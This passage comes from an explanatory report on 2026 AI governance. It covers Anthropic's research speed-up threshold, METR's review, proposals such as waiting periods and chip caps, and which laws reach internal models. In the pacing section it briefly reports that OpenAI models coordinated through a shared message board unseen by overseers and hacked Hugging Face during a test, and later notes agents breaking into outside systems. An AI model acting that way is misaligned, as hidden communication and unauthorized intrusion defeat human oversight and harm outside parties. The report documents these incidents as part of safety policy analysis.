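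METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. Later evidence reassured it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic had reached the right answer, but its published reasons would not have justified it. Partial automation soon became the main concern.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the public version, Anthropic disclosed only that it was below the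 twofold threshold.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report alongside its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that on her reading of the assessment and the policy, the threshold "has already been crossed".

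Anthropic's position changed within days, as Zinner (2026) shows from the company's documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an amended share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

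### When the developer measures itself

Reporting only whether an estimate passes a threshold is least informative when the estimate is close to it, as with the speed-up of 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private figures. If such an estimate had a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 54% chance that the true figure was below 2. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be slightly more likely to be true than false, but it would still mislead most readers. Publishing the estimate with its range would avoid this.

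A company can also choose the baseline for measuring its speed-up. By METR's figures, Anthropic is working about 2 times as fast as it did in the past, but about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. The current threshold uses the comparison with the past, while the August statement, as Benzinga reports it, used the comparison with working without AI.

Outside review also takes time. METR's verdict on the July models appeared 113 days after the date it concerned. At twice the old pace, 113 days brings as much progress as about seven and a half months did before. The review was careful and unusually well informed, but a warning this late can't affect how a company uses those models.

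Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met based on a forecast rather than waiting for firmer evidence, so the rule about expected progress worked as intended. It probably helped that the declaration had so little effect on the company, which had less reason to dispute a threshold when crossing it did not stop its work. Under a policy that required a halt, the difference between 1.97 and 2 could be worth billions of dollars, and a developer would be a poor judge of whether it had reached the threshold. An outside body would need the same data that METR saw, and the public would have to trust its verdict, because METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

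### Proposals to slow the loop

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meetings proposed barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". Companies could say they already comply, because people start most of the agents and approve the results. Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the statement, argue that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand what the AI wrote. They would require a passed comprehension audit before development continues.

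In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when to use it. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes an incident that alarmed people in the debate that followed. OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

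Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and other major developers backed him. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

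Amodei's most original proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he argues comes in degrees. Companies have used models for years to speed up chip operations and filter data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, and he thinks no company should attempt that. Between these extremes, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Staff and evaluators could study the model during the wait, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.

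Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens. Developers would agree not to build models below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor them. The limit would apply before anyone knew what a model could do, and would not require agreement on how dangerous it was.

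But a limit on pretraining perplexity would be difficult to enforce. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexities are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect progress outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would stay above the limit.

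The AI Futures Project favours limiting the chips used for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that a cap limit the share used to make models more capable. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or support safety research. Their example company uses 64% of its chips for capabilities research, and they analyse a cap of 15%.

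### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's estimates of how much time Anthropic's measures would buy. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the waiting periods through the group's latest model separately. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

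| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all office work |
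| 15% cap on chips for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay sets progress back by only an estimated two to three days because it postpones one training run while research continues. That loss is the same as if research ran about 6% slower for six weeks. Anthropic's agents can still write code and run experiments with existing models, and whatever they discover can go into the postponed run. If better methods are equivalent to 10x more compute each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, six weeks of research adds a multiplier of about 1.3x, so the model arrives later but is better than it would have been. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

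The delay still gives staff the full six weeks before training begins to improve security and alignment, which was its stated purpose. The modelled figure measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, though researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose the uplift from the best available model doubles every 180 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers have the uplift of 60 days earlier, which is 2^(−60/180), or 79%, of the newest model's. By Greenblatt's formula, that slows software progress by only about 12%. But the loss builds up because slower research also delays each later model, so a 60-day wait can cause a 126-day delay.

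A cap on chips would slow software progress more. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% would leave researchers with less than a quarter of their former computing power. Even if labour stayed the same, the formula implies that software progress would fall to about 52% of its earlier rate. It would probably fall further, because AI researchers also need chips to run on.

All the delays in the table come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. The group's August model did not predict the present speed-up, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The ranking is more reliable because it follows from how much research each measure stops. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates his waiting period would provide only a few months.

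### Objections to slowing down

Some critics distrust the people making the proposals. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to its own advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Compulsory testing and resident evaluators would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. But the waiting period would hold back whichever company has the strongest unreleased model, so it would be an odd way for a leader to protect its position. The objection is more convincing against the fixed costs than against the waiting period, and exempting companies far from the frontier would answer much of it.

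Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on its own, and that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic did adopt two measures on its own, but both were small.

Some researchers who take the danger seriously doubt that anyone can draw a usable line. Bodkin and colleagues report that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers were sceptical about defining effective red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's fairly concrete threshold illustrates the difficulty,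 since METR judged that the models that may have crossed it posed a low risk of catastrophe. Waiting periods and chip caps avoid part of this problem because they apply all the time, so no one has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a "significantly" more capable model, or as capabilities research.

The fear of less careful rivals is harder to answer. If a company or country slows down for long and a competitor a few months behind does not, the competitor takes the lead. With a six-month lead, for example, a developer could wait four months and stay ahead, but a cap that delayed it by a year would put it behind unless the competitor accepted the cap too. The measures a country can take alone are therefore the ones that delay development the least.

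Amodei and the AI Futures Project draw different conclusions from this. In September, Amodei proposed talking with China about safety while continuing to limit chip exports to preserve the American lead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In July, the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

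The disagreement is largely about how close researchers are to building superintelligent AI safely. If they need only another year or two, domestic rules and export controls might provide much of that time. If they need a decade, no plausible lead is long enough. Amodei says that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

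### Which rules reach internal models

Many rules for AI take effect when a company offers a model to others. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these rules therefore miss the risks of the company's earlier internal use. Some of the recent security incidents also involved models that the public could not use.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on companies that put them on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble indicates that purely internal use doesn't normally count as putting a model on the market, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Once a company sells a model with systemic risk, it must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. These duties might not cover a model that never leaves the company, even if it did much of the development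 work on one that the company sells. The scope of the exemption is disputed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state can penalise a company that doesn't follow its published framework, which gives voluntary policies some legal force. But each company writes its own framework, and the state can enforce very little if that framework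 requires few actions when its threshold is reached. New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Doubling the pace of research does not qualify by itself, even if it leaves much less time to prevent such an incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors inside a company could examine models the public never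 sees, if the standards give them access. Neither the EU's act nor California's makes a company wait before it uses a new model to build the next one.
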